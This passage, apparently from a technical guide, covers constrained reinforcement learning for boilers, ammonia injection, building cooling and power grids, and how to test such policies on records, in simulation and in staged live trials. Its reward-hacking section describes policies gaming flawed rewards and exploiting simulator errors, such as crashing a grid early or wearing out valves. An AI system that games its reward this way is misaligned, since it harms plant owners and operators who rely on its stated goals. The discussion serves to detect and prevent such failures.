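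Neither policy keeps the room hot for exactly the 10% of the time that the limit allows. A mixture of the two does, and it meets the limit with the fewest units, about 1.9. The 2025 survey notes that constrained problems sometimes need such a mixture. An algorithm that outputs a single fixed policy may instead alternate during training between a policy that is too cautious and one that breaks the limit, so the result can depend on when the developers stop training.

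Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, avoid these swings by allowing the multipliers to rise but not fall. They trained a policy in simulation to match the output of a 320-megawatt nuclear reactor design to demand, with a separate multiplier for each of two temperature limits. With the multipliers fixed at 0.1, the simulated plant violated a limit for 37% of the test time. This fell to 0.33% with multipliers of 0.4, but was 0.49% at 0.5. Adjusting the multipliers during training reduced it to 0.15%. This is good evidence for adjusting the multipliers during training instead of guessing fixed values, but even the best policy sometimes broke a limit. When the team moved a policy to a more detailed simulator, its actions began to oscillate as a temperature approached its limit, which made other parts of the plant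 unstable.

### What a limit on average cost permits

A policy can satisfy C(π) ≤ l and still exceed the plant's operating limits every day. Suppose the cost is 1 whenever furnace pressure is out of range and 0 otherwise, and the threshold allows an average of 1% (an illustrative figure, not DeepThermal's actual rate). With one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, the pressure may be out of range at about 29 of them. The average is about the same whether these are 29 separate half-minute excursions or a single one of more than 14 minutes.

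In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) call limits on expected cost "soft constraints" and consider them unacceptable in safety-critical industrial applications. This criticism applies to the formulation used in DeepThermal, whose lead author also co-wrote the later paper.

Soft constraints can be reasonable. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) points out that practical settings often tolerate some violations, for instance because the limit already includes a safety margin. A limit on the average also suits harm that accumulates, such as total emissions over an hour, but it is a poor fit where a single violation can trip the boiler.

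An owner could still limit the average number of breaches but set the limit far lower. Sun and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one breach can't exceed the expected number of breaches. Keeping the expected number at 0.01 a day, or one in 288,000 decisions, therefore gives at least a 99% chance of a day without a breach. They acknowledge that limits derived this way are over-conservative. At that rate, DeepThermal's one to two million records would also contain only three to seven breaches, too few for a model to learn what leads to them.

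Combining the costs also lets a policy violate one limit more often if it violates another less often. Suppose pressure and steam temperature have equal weights and each is out of range 1% of the time, which just meets a combined threshold of 2%. If the policy learns to control temperature perfectly, it could let pressure go out of range 2% of the time, or about 58 times a day, without changing the combined cost, although the plant may be much less safe. The same can happen across operating conditions. DeepThermal uses one multiplier for all the states in its training data, so good compliance at the usual load can offset violations at a rare one.

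The cost is also an estimate. DeepThermal trains a neural network, Q_c, to predict the discounted cost that follows a given state and action. Careful operators leave few violations for it to learn from. If its estimates are too low, λ falls and the limit stops having any effect, while the training figures show full compliance. Optimisation makes this more likely because it favours actions with underestimated costs, just as it favours those with overestimated rewards. Zhan and colleagues guard against overestimated rewards by training two networks and using the lower prediction. They train only one network for cost because the lower of two predictions could understate it, but using the higher would have been a comparable safeguard.

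Zhan and colleagues tested their method on a simulated running robot with a limit on the total force its joints could apply. The total stayed below the limit at all three settings they tried. This supports the claim that the algorithm can keep to an average limit in a benchmark, but it doesn't show how often a boiler would exceed an individual limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing Lagrangian training with a hard safety filter, which checks each action during operation.

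### What rewards leave out

Rewards tend to include what a plant measures continuously. Equipment wear is difficult to include because it builds up over months, and no sensor shows which action caused it. Sun and colleagues note that repeated temperature swings can make reactor components fail, which is one reason they limit temperatures. Unplanned shutdowns are rare, so a year or two of records may contain very few, and a penalty for them would hardly influence training. If designers model only one machine, the reward leaves out effects on other equipment.

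Discounting also gives slow damage too little weight. Zhan and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their benchmark tests. With a decision every 30 seconds, that value would give an effect six hours away less than a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. Corrosion that appears after several weeks would have almost no weight, even if the reward included it.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy scores well on the written reward but badly on the goal behind it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a written reward as "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They prove that, across all randomised policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, which would leave nothing to optimise. Leaving a term out of the written reward is therefore rarely harmless. The theorem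 doesn't establish whether training will find a policy that raises the written reward while lowering the true one, or how much damage that policy would do.

The examples from energy research come from simulators. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a simple task in which a policy chooses how many chillers to run, with no temperature limits. The highest-scoring policy runs none, because chillers use the most power. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns of a less obvious failure in grid training, where a run ends when the grid collapses. If every step earns −1, a policy that crashes the grid at step 5 scores −5, which is better than the −100 earned by keeping it going for 100 steps. The paper avoids this by using a reward that is positive in most situations.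 Researchers anticipated the problem in both cases, so neither example shows that it has occurred in an operating plant.

A flaw in the reward can also stay hidden until the policy becomes more capable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studied faulty rewards in traffic control, pandemic response, blood-glucose monitoring and a video game. In a simulated motorway merge, smaller policy models let a car join the traffic, while larger ones exploited the flaw by stopping the car. An owner should therefore review the reward again before switching to a larger network, even if the smaller one behaved well.

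A boiler policy might exploit its reward through ordinary-looking valve movements. In an invented example, moving the air valves at every step gains 0.02 percentage points of efficiency, so the policy recommends up to 2,880 movements per valve per day, where an operator might make 50. The reward would rise, but the valves would wear out early and increase maintenance costs. Designers can add a penalty for each movement. *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network* (2021) describes a grid-operation simulator that penalises switching actions in this way, and also penalises grid layouts far from the one dispatchers know.

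### A second case: ammonia injection

Many coal plants remove NOx by spraying ammonia into the exhaust gas, which then passes over a catalyst that converts the NOx to nitrogen and water. Too little ammonia leaves NOx in the exhaust, while excess ammonia passes through unreacted, which engineers call *ammonia slip*. NETL, a US Department of Energy laboratory, notes that this wastes a costly chemical. The excess also pollutes the air and forms salts that corrode the equipment, according to *Selective Catalytic Reduction System Ammonia Injection Control Based on Deep Deterministic Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Researchers have written the objective for this process in three ways.

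The simplest objective rewards only NOx control. Hedrick, Reynolds and colleagues used minus the squared difference between measured NOx and its target as the reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Adaptation of Model Predictive Controllers*. Their learned policy adjusts how far ahead a model predictive controller plans, rather than setting the ammonia flow itself. In one simulated test, after further learning, it reduced the total squared error by 38% compared with standard control. Because the reward doesn't include ammonia slip, a controller could hold NOx on target by injecting more ammonia if the gas cooled and the catalyst became less effective, with little loss of reward. The team did recognise a similar risk in the controller's penalties on control movements. These may need to account for equipment wear, so the team didn't let the learned policy change them and asked for people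 to validate them.

Xie and colleagues include both NOx and ammonia slip in the reward, with a weight of 0.5, which they describe as treating the two pollutants as equally important. Raising the weight makes the policy inject more ammonia. In a test on a simulator learned from plant data, the policy increased injection partway through, and NOx fell from about 28 to 26 milligrams per cubic metre while slip rose slightly. Whether this was a good trade depends on the plant's permit and its corrosion costs, neither of which the 0.5 represents.

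Hedrick and colleagues also tested a model predictive controller that sets a limit on NOx and minimises ammonia slip. This is closer to how an emissions permit works, since a plant usually gains little from going well below its limit. With the limit at the normal NOx level, the controller used 0.94% less ammonia than standard control in a simulated disturbance, and 5.4% less with a slightly higher limit. The tighter limit therefore removed most of the possible saving. The limit was also soft, and NOx still drifted from its normal level.

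The two power-plant cases are connected because a boiler policy that allowed more NOx to save coal would require the downstream equipment to use more ammonia to remove it, with a greater risk of ammonia slip. DeepThermal's tests at Nanning measured NOx before the exhaust reached the ammonia system and found it fairly stable, so there is no sign that this happened. But DeepThermal's 0.2 weight has to account for all of those downstream effects, and an owner should check that it is large enough.

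### Stricter limits and what they cost

The smallest improvement is to give each variable its own threshold and multiplier, as *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does. The policy can no longer offset a pressure breach with good temperature control. It loses some efficiency when offsetting would have been harmless, and each limit still applies only on average.

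A stricter method rejects any action that the model predicts will break a limit. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues used this method in building-cooling experiments with Trane, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their reward is minus the energy used, and 24 limits cover the other requirements. For each of about 100,000 candidate actions, a group of neural networks predicts the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each limited quantity will reach over a fixed period. Where the limit is a maximum u, the system keeps the action only if μ + ασ ≤ u. Here μ is the average prediction, σ is how much the networks' predictions differ, and α sets the safety margin.

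This approach doesn't require setting a penalty for each violation, which Luo and colleagues found very hard to elicit. It can guarantee limits on the actions themselves, such as a minimum setpoint, but limits on the resulting conditions are only as reliable as the system's predictions. The system still used about 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controllers at the two sites, so separate limits don't have to eliminate the benefit. The margin reduces the savings most in unfamiliar conditions, where the networks disagree and the system may reject good actions along with bad ones.

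Zheng and colleagues change the quantity under the limit from the total of all violations to the worst one. They define h(s) as positive when state s breaks a limit, and calculate

V(s) = min over policies of max over future steps of h(s_t).

If V(s) is zero or less, at least one policy can stay within the limits from that state onwards. The method then maximises reward using only actions that keep this possible. If V(s) is positive, a violation is unavoidable, so the method ignores the reward and tries to minimise the violation. Because V(s) uses the maximum violation over time, safe steps can't offset a dangerous one.

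The authors say that hard limits inevitably make policies more conservative and reduce their reward. In the invented server room, banning hot intervals raises electricity use from about 1.9 to 2 units (roughly 5%). Yet on a standard set of simulated tasks, the authors' method was the only one tested that met the safety requirement every time, and it earned the highest reward on most of the tasks. It still has to learn V(s) from recorded data, so a boiler with few recorded violations remains a difficult case.

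None of these methods can enforce a limit that nobody wrote down, so operators should review the reward before training begins. One practical test is to have them rank several recorded shifts from best to worst, then compare their ranking with the reward's. If a shift scores well but operators dislike it, they can usually explain what the reward is missing. It is easier to ask them for limits ("never above 540 °C") than for trade-offs ("how much coal is one degree worth?"). Similarly, Luo and colleagues chose a fixed planning period over discounting partly because facility managers find it easier to understand.

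The review should include any bonus that developers add to speed up learning, because some bonuses may change which policy is best. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites a 1999 proof that a bonus of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ assigns a number to each state, leaves the best policy unchanged.

Penalising a policy for departing from the settings operators know can reduce its performance, because the penalty also applies to unfamiliar settings that might save the most coal. The owner can measure this effect by training one policy with the penalty and one without, then asking operators to examine the cases where the two recommend different settings.

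## Testing on recorded data and in simulation

A policy with a well-chosen reward can still give bad advice if it has learned the wrong effects of its actions. Engineers can check for this without risk to the plant by testing the policy against past records or in a simulator. These tests are weakest for the most important recommendations, those that differ from what operators usually do.

### Why accurate predictions do not validate a recommendation

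McKinsey's *An AI power play* describes a tool that the consultancy helped to build for Vistra, a US power company. The tool recommends settings that reduce a power station's heat rate, the amount of fuel it needs for each unit of electricity. For the Martin Lake plant in Texas, the team trained a neural network on two years of data. Once the models were "accurate to 99 percent or higher" and had passed what McKinsey calls rigorous real-world tests, engineers turned them into software that advises operators every 30 minutes. McKinsey reports an efficiency gain of more than 2% at Martin Lake after three months, and an average of 1% at another 67 generating units.

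The account doesn't define the 99% accuracy figure or describe the tests, which may have been much better evidence. Suppose the figure means that predictions were, on average, within 1% of the measured heat rate. At a unit whose heat rate rarely differs from its average by more than 1%, a model that always predicted the average, whatever the settings, would meet that standard. A 1% error is also as large as the gain that the tool is supposed to find.

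Searching for the best setting makes prediction errors more harmful. Suppose 100 settings all have the same true heat rate, and the model's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1%. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 2.5% below the truth on average. The software would recommend that setting and forecast a saving of about 2.5%, although no saving exists.

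A model with a low average error can also make large errors at rare settings. If one record in a thousand has a certain combination of valve positions, the model could be wrong by 10% on all of those records and its average error would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points. Operators already know how the plant behaves at its usual settings, so recommendations are most useful for unusual settings, where the model has the least data.

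An accurate model may also be wrong about cause and effect. Suppose operators add air whenever the coal is wet, and no sensor measures moisture. Wet coal burns less efficiently, so the records show extra air together with low efficiency. The model can predict efficiency well from the air setting as long as operators keep this habit. But if it recommends less air when the coal is wet and operators follow the recommendation, the flame gets less air than it needs.

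A consultant who develops such tools describes a partial check in Power Magazine's *Unlocking Power Plant Efficiency*. Engineers use a technique called SHAP to estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction, then compare the estimates with thermodynamics. Some discrepancies have led them to badly calibrated sensors. The check could also expose the wet-coal mistake if someone at the plant knows how moisture affects the flame and thinks to look.

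### How DeepThermal learned from an imperfect simulator

Zhan and colleagues considered an accurate simulator of a whole boiler impossible to build, so for DeepThermal they trained an approximate one on the plant's records. It is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier time steps, and its structure follows the physical process. One block predicts the next state of the coal mills. Its memory feeds a second block for burning, which feeds a third for steam. The network reads 20 time steps and predicts the next 10, which cover about three to five minutes. During training, the researchers added noise to the inputs and sometimes replaced real measurements with the network's own predictions, so that it would learn to cope with its earlier errors.

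The simulator's reported root-mean-square error is 0.000654 and its mean absolute error is 0.00155, against 0.00169 and 0.0250 for the best of four standard forecasting methods. The simulator's two figures can't both be right if they describe the same errors. Root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large errors, so it can never be smaller than mean absolute error, but it is smaller for the simulator and for three of the other methods.

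One possible explanation is that the square root was never taken. All five pairs of figures would then be possible, and the simulator's root-mean-square error would be about 0.026, roughly 40 times the printed value. The simulator would still rank first, but the table doesn't give units or state how far ahead the predictions run, so an owner can't tell whether the simulator is accurate enough to detect an efficiency gain of half a percentage point.

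Errors also grow when each prediction becomes the input for the next. If every step adds a new error of the same size and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the total after ten steps is about 16 times the error of a single step.

Training then searches for actions that score well in the simulator, including those that score well only because the simulator is wrong, which researchers call exploiting the simulator's errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts that closing an air valve raises efficiency, the policy will learn to close the valve. The DeepThermal paper's benchmark tests contain a likely example. MBPO, an earlier method that trains on a learned simulator without penalising doubtful predictions, scored 140 on a simulated hopping robot, while the behaviour in its training records averaged 1,022. With more varied records from the same kind of robot, MBPO scored 1,601 against an average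 of 471. Plant records are probably closer to the less varied set, because operators tend to follow the same practices every day.

#### Filters and the penalty on unfamiliar actions

DeepThermal's training algorithm, MORE, relies only partly on its simulator. It starts from real recorded states, uses the simulator to predict what happens under the current policy, and applies two filters to each predicted step.

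The first filter measures *model sensitivity*. MORE adds K small random disturbances ε₁, …, ε_K to a state s and action a, and calculates how much the prediction f varies:

u = Var[f((s, a) + ε_i) − f(s, a)].

If u reaches a threshold, MORE discards the step. The second filter measures *data density*, or how common a combination of state and action is in the records. A second neural network, trained to compress and reconstruct the records, provides an approximate density p. If p is above a threshold l_p, the predicted step enters training unchanged. Otherwise MORE reduces its reward r to

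r / (1 + κ(l_p − p)),

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 5, the value in the benchmark tests, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.6 if the density is 0.1 below the threshold. The training data then combine real records, familiar predictions and penalised unfamiliar ones, so the policy can go somewhat beyond what operators have tried.

Each filter can miss an error. If operators rarely moved a valve, the simulator may have learned that the valve has no effect. Its predictions would then be steady but wrong, and the sensitivity filter would accept them. The density filter should catch this case, but it combines 130 to 220 values into a single score, so one extreme valve position may barely lower the score.

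MORE also applies the penalty only to the reward, not to the predicted cost, which represents broken limits. If the simulator fails to predict a pressure violation after an unfamiliar action, training lowers the action's reward but still treats the action as safe. An owner could ask the developers to raise the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions as well.

The right thresholds depend on the data. MORE sets each one as a percentile of the values in the records. On varied records from a simulated running robot, a sensitivity setting of 70% worked better than 40%, and the best density setting was 10%. On records from a single partly trained policy, 40% worked better for both. Zhan and colleagues could compare these settings because they could run each finished policy on the simulated robot. A boiler owner cannot test a policy this way before it reaches the plant, and the paper's list of boiler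 settings omits both percentages.

MORE ranked first on two of the six benchmark datasets, second on three and third on one. This is reasonable evidence that the filters help, but the developers left the safety limits out of these comparisons and tested them separately, only on the simulated running robot.

### Estimating a new policy's performance from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. It doesn't always need a simulator. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and μ(a | s) the probability that the behaviour policy (the operators and existing controllers) chose it. Their ratio at step t is ρ_t = π(a_t | s_t) / μ(a_t | s_t). There are three standard methods.

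*Importance sampling* gives more weight to recorded sequences that the new policy would have been likely to produce. For n sequences of H steps, where G_i is the total discounted reward of sequence i, the estimate is

V_IS = (1/n) Σ_i (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H) G_i,

using the ratios from sequence i. Suppose the operators of the invented server room chose the slow fan in a warm room 20% of the time. To evaluate "always slow" over one interval, the method counts each slow-fan record five times and gives the other records no weight.

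This method assumes *overlap*, meaning the operators had some chance of choosing every action the new policy might choose. It also needs accurate values of μ, which engineers usually have to estimate because nobody recorded how likely an operator was to make a different choice. Finally, the records must include everything that affected both the operators' choices and the results. The unmeasured moisture in the wet-coal example breaks this condition, and it would also distort the results of the other two methods.

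*Fitted Q evaluation* trains a model, Q(s, a), to predict the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards. It starts with Q₀ = 0 and repeatedly fits a new version to the records:

Q_{k+1} = the Q that minimises Σ [Q(s, a) − (r + γQ_k(s′, π(s′)))]².

Here π(s′) is the new policy's action in the next state. The estimate is the average of Q(s₁, π(s₁)) over the starting states. The method doesn't need μ. It assumes that the model can represent the true values and the target values at each round, and that the records cover the states and actions the new policy would reach. Where the records don't cover them, the model extrapolates without warning. DeepThermal trains its reward networks with almost the same formula, so evaluating the policy with those networks would repeat the networks' errors. The evaluation needs a new model and records that the developers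 didn't use for training.

*Doubly robust estimation* starts with the predictions of such a model, Q̂, and uses the recorded rewards to correct them. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t (r_t + γV_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)),

where V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the new policy's choices and the value after the last step is zero. The average of V₁ over all sequences is the estimate. The method takes its name from the fact that, given overlap, it is reliable if either μ or Q̂ is accurate. If both are wrong, it may be no better than the simpler methods.

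#### How quickly overlap disappears

Suppose operators chose the action that a new policy would recommend 90% of the time, independently at each step. With a step every 30 seconds, an hour has 120 steps, and the probability that all of them match is

0.9¹²⁰ ≈ 0.0000032, or about 3 in a million.

One million records contain about 8,300 such hours. The expected number of hours that match throughout is therefore about 0.03, so importance sampling would almost certainly give every hour a weight of zero. If one hour did match, its weight would be about 310,000 and the estimate would be 37 times that hour's reward. The plant would need about 35 years of records to expect one match.

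A 90% match rate is an optimistic assumption for a boiler. Valve positions are continuous, so engineers have to decide how close counts as a match. If each of 30 controls matched 90% of the time independently, all 30 would match in only 4% of steps.

The other methods don't remove the problem. In doubly robust estimation, ρ becomes zero at the first mismatch, and the estimate then depends on Q̂ alone. At 90% agreement, this happens after an average of nine matching steps, or four and a half minutes. Fitted Q evaluation estimates the result for the whole hour, but most of that estimate is extrapolation.

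Effects over shorter periods are much easier to test. A five-minute period has ten steps, and the recommendations match the recorded actions at all ten 35% of the time, so a million records would contain about 35,000 matching periods. That is enough to check whether the recommended settings improve combustion over five minutes, but not to detect soot that builds up over a week. Matching periods are also more common when a policy acts less often. With one decision every ten minutes and the same 90% agreement, every decision would match in 53% of hours.

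Developers should report the *effective sample size* with any weighted estimate. It equals (Σw_i)² / Σw_i², where w_i is the weight of sequence i. An estimate from 8,300 hours with an effective sample size of 3 is about as dependable as one from three hours.

### What the grid competitions measured

Grid researchers have better simulators than boiler engineers do, because the equations for power flow are well established. They can test a policy on a simulated grid and count the blackouts. Many use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. RTE also started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network.

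The first competition ran for six weeks in 2019 and ended with ten secret test scenarios, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). Its grid had 14 connection points, or buses, and 20 lines. The 2020 grids were much larger, with 59 lines in one of that year's competitions, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

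*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the largest of the 2020 competitions, which had more than 300 participants. Each program controlled a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. It could switch connections, which costs little, or pay generators to change their output (*redispatching*), which costs a lot. A run ended as soon as any customer lost supply. The score, averaged over 24 test weeks, was 0 for a program that did no better than doing nothing, 80 for one that survived every week, and up to 100 for one that also cut operating costs. An immediate blackout scored −100.

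One track of the competition tested robustness by having an "opponent" cut heavily loaded lines at random times. The winner scored 59.26, while the organisers' own rule-based system scored about 25, so the learned policies improved on a simple alternative. The other track tested adaptability to different shares of renewable energy. Reinforcement learning won that track with 51.06, but a program that simulated 200 expert-chosen switching actions and picked from them came second with 49.32, less than two points behind.

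Every program failed to complete the same nine of the 24 weeks on the robustness track, almost all of them in winter, when demand is high. On the adaptability track, the seven weeks that nobody completed had the highest shares of renewables, 27% and 32%. The training data covered shares from 10% to 30%, so the weeks at 32% were just outside the training range. No participant won the points for lower costs.

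The top ten programs on each track all simulated their proposed actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues conclude that the teams using reinforcement learning didn't fully trust its decisions alone. The scores therefore reflect a policy combined with a simulator and expert rules, and an owner who removed the simulator and rules would have an untested system.

#### Results since 2022

A team from the Austrian company enliteAI won the 2022 competition by combining a learned switching policy with a conventional redispatching optimiser. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) that the combination had a survival rate of 82%, against 75% for redispatching alone, and reduced redispatching costs by 60%. They expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators would avoid some of the less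 useful switching.

They also tested the switching plans against forecast errors. After the policy had made its plans, they changed wind output by 10% across the grid, or by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made it much worse than doing nothing, with overloads that the team calls potentially disastrous. These cases would not have been visible in an average. The test covered only switching, so redispatching might have corrected some of them. An operator would still need to know which plans are this fragile before choosing one.

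*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard set of Grid2Op tasks designed with grid operators. The table gives the average share of a simulated month that each grid stayed in operation. It shows the best of three common learning algorithms for each grid, first alone and then with a simple rule. One version of the rule leaves the grid alone while no line is above 95% of its capacity, and the other also restores the original layout.

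| Grid and disturbances | Learned policy alone | With a simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, planned maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 buses, maintenance and sudden line outages | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 buses, maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 buses, maintenance, outages and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The near-perfect result on the smallest grid doesn't carry over to the larger ones. Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours and tested basic algorithms, so specialised systems such as enliteAI's can do better. Adding a rule raised one algorithm's survival on the smallest grid from 0.07 to 0.86.

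Marchesini and colleagues trained policies for the 14-bus grid with safety limits, using the Lagrangian method, which penalizes violations during training. These policies had trouble keeping the grid running and overloaded lines more severely than policies trained without the limits. The researchers suspect that the limits made the training problem harder to solve. A developer's statement that training included safety limits therefore can't replace counting violations in a test.

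Even the small grid becomes difficult when lines fail unexpectedly. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* tested policies on a 14-bus grid with an opponent that disconnects lines. Policies trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, completed none of the test runs and survived less than 5% of the steps. The set-up differs from that of Marchesini and colleagues, so the gap between the two results can't be attributed to the opponent alone, but it does show that a score of 0.99 under planned maintenance is poor evidence of how a policy will handle sudden faults.

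#### The distance from a control room

Simulated faults are often milder than real ones. In the Grid2Op experiments of *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), a simulated opponent disconnects lines from a fixed list and waits between attacks, and the simulator reconnects each line automatically. On a real grid, any line can fail and the repair may take days. Operators must keep the system able to survive the loss of any single component (N-1 security). Marchesini and colleagues recommend testing such losses exhaustively instead of leaving them to a random opponent. They add that real grids can have thousands of buses, that Grid2Op uses synthetic data, and that operators can't connect every piece of equipment in every way the simulator allows.

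*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US Department of Energy, found that very little research on machine learning for grids had led to validated systems in live operation. The reasons it lists include unproven performance on large or constantly changing grids and a lack of realistic data on adverse conditions. That finding is five years old, but the 2023 paper on the enliteAI system still described use in a real control room as a long way off. The system can produce suggestions in under three seconds, so computing time isn't the main obstacle.

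### A test procedure

The steps below apply to a boiler, a cooling system or a grid, although the faults differ. The owner should agree on the pass marks before the developers see any results.

1. Set aside the final test records. Divide the data by date, because a random split puts nearly identical neighbouring records in both sets. Give the developers one set for tuning and keep another locked until the end. In the 2020 grid competition, one team's score fell by ten points when it moved from the tuning scenarios to the hidden ones.
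2. Test the simulator on the effects of actions. Find times when operators made a clear change, simulate the following hour and compare the predicted effect with the measured one. If the typical error is larger than the claimed saving, the simulator can't support the claim.
3. Check the overlap. For each recommendation, count the past cases with a similar state and action. Report off-policy estimates with their effective sample sizes, and list the recommendations that have no support in the records.
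4. Compare the policy with simple alternatives. These should include leaving the settings alone, the existing controller with its settings properly adjusted, and a short list of expert rules.
5. Cause rare events deliberately. In a boiler, these include the loss of a coal mill or fan and a sudden drop in demand. Go through every single-component failure, vary the moment at which it occurs, and leave the failed component out of service. Then test the combinations that engineers consider credible.
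6. Corrupt the sensor readings. Freeze a reading, delay it, remove it, or let it drift slowly. Enter a wrong coal analysis. If an oxygen sensor reads 4% when the true value is 3%, a policy that aims for 3% will cut the air until only about 2% remains. Record how far the recommendation moves and whether the software gives a warning.
7. Apply stress. Use unfamiliar coal, extreme weather and loads at the edge of the training range. Carry out only some of the recommended actions, as a busy operator might. Change the simulator's own assumptions too, and repeat the tests in a second simulator if one exists.
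8. Examine the worst runs as well as the average. Engineers should explain every run that breaks a hard limit, even if the policy saves fuel overall.

The rule from the discussion of integrity levels gives a rough number of runs for the fifth step. If a policy handles 3,000 independently varied cases of a fault without a failure, its failure rate for that fault in the simulator is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Running the same case 3,000 times would provide almost no evidence about that rate.

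Many grid operators already have a second simulator for the seventh step, the one they use to train dispatchers. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe these simulators as the most realistic environment for practising particular events, but hard to maintain and limited to scripted scenarios. That makes them better suited to a few dozen carefully chosen emergencies than to thousands of random runs.

A policy that passes simulation tests has handled the chosen cases in a particular simulator. The result doesn't establish how often those cases occur at the plant, and the simulator may leave out the mechanism that causes a failure. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a European disturbance in which a device that joined two parts of a substation opened. This overloaded several lines, and within 20 seconds the grid had split in two. The usual planning studies had neglected this kind of failure because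 their models didn't represent the switches inside substations. A switching policy tested on the same models could have passed every run and still made the grid more vulnerable to such a failure.

Rare events may be missing from the plant records used to train a simulator. If the records contain no fan failure, they provide no evidence of how the furnace responds to one, and a thousand simulated failures would reveal little about how the policy would handle a real one. Engineers need a physics-based model or data from similar plants for those cases. Without either, they should record the event as untested and exclude it from the policy's permitted operating range. Even a policy that passes every other test should start in shadow mode.

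## Testing on the live plant

Live testing exposes a policy to sensor faults, weather and wear that no simulator reproduces in full. The owner can limit the risk by increasing the policy's influence in four stages. Before each stage, the owner should write down what evidence will justify moving to the next and what will end the stage early.

### Four stages and their stop criteria

The criteria below are illustrative. A real plant needs its own numbers, agreed with the operators.

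| Stage | Enter when | Stop or step back when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | The policy has passed its tests on recorded data and in simulation, and live inputs match the training data in units and timing | It proposes a setting outside the written limits, or gives no usable output for more than 1% of the time |
| Advisory | It has run for a month without either fault, and experienced operators have reviewed its largest disagreements with them | Following the advice breaks a limit, or moves the plant the opposite way from the prediction more often than agreed |
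| Limited closed-loop: it acts on part of the equipment, within a narrow range | A controlled trial has shown a benefit, and the fallback has taken over correctly in deliberate switch-off tests | It breaks a hard limit, the fallback fails, or the protection system acts and engineers can't rule out the policy as the cause |
| Wider use: more equipment, a wider range or more hours | The previous stage has covered the conditions that the policy will now meet | Any of the closed-loop criteria applies, conditions leave the tested range, or the savings fall below an agreed level |

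A low prediction error isn't enough to justify putting a model into shadow mode. Luo and colleagues found that early versions of their building-cooling model didn't use the actions and predicted energy use from the state alone. The existing controller had nearly always chosen the same actions in the same conditions, so the model could predict well without learning what the actions did. The team compiled a few dozen relationships known to cooling engineers, such as that running too many chillers at low load wastes electricity, and tested whether the model's predictions followed them. The score on these tests became the main factor in whether the team deployed a new version. Some changes that improved the score increased the ordinary prediction error.

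Shadow mode is an easy way to find data faults. Luo and colleagues encountered frozen sensors, sudden jumps in readings, and limits written in different units from the measurements. They also regularly compared the policy's choices with the existing controller's. Several times, the existing controller had taken an action that the written limits prohibited for the policy, so the team worked with the equipment maker to relax those limits.

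Shadow mode can't measure savings, because nobody carries out the recommendations. It also tests the policy only in states that the operators' actions produced. A policy may recommend sensible small changes in those states but push the plant into unfamiliar ones after controlling it for an hour.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a six-month advisory stage at a Japanese synthetic-rubber plant. Operators of one distillation column had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. During the advisory stage, they reviewed a policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. One recommendation every 15 minutes would add up to about 17,000 in six months, with enough time for a person to consider each one. A boiler policy that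 recommends 30 to 50 settings at once would be much harder to review this way.

The decision to end a stage should depend on what has happened during it as well as on how long it has lasted. Running a boiler at steady load for three months provides no evidence about how the recommendations would perform during a sudden change in demand or with a new type of coal. The owner can either wait for those conditions to occur or exclude them from the next stage.

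### What DeepThermal's trials measured

Zhan and colleagues tested DeepThermal at the Nanning plant by comparing the boiler before and after an operator followed its recommendations. Combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52 percentage points at a load of 270 megawatts, 0.31 at 290 and 0.48 at 310, in about an hour each time. In three tests at Langfang in July 2020, the maximum gains were 0.56 points at 250 megawatts, 0.65 at 200 and 0.51 at 300. Zhan and colleagues report that their tests lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, but one of the Langfang tests ran for just over two.

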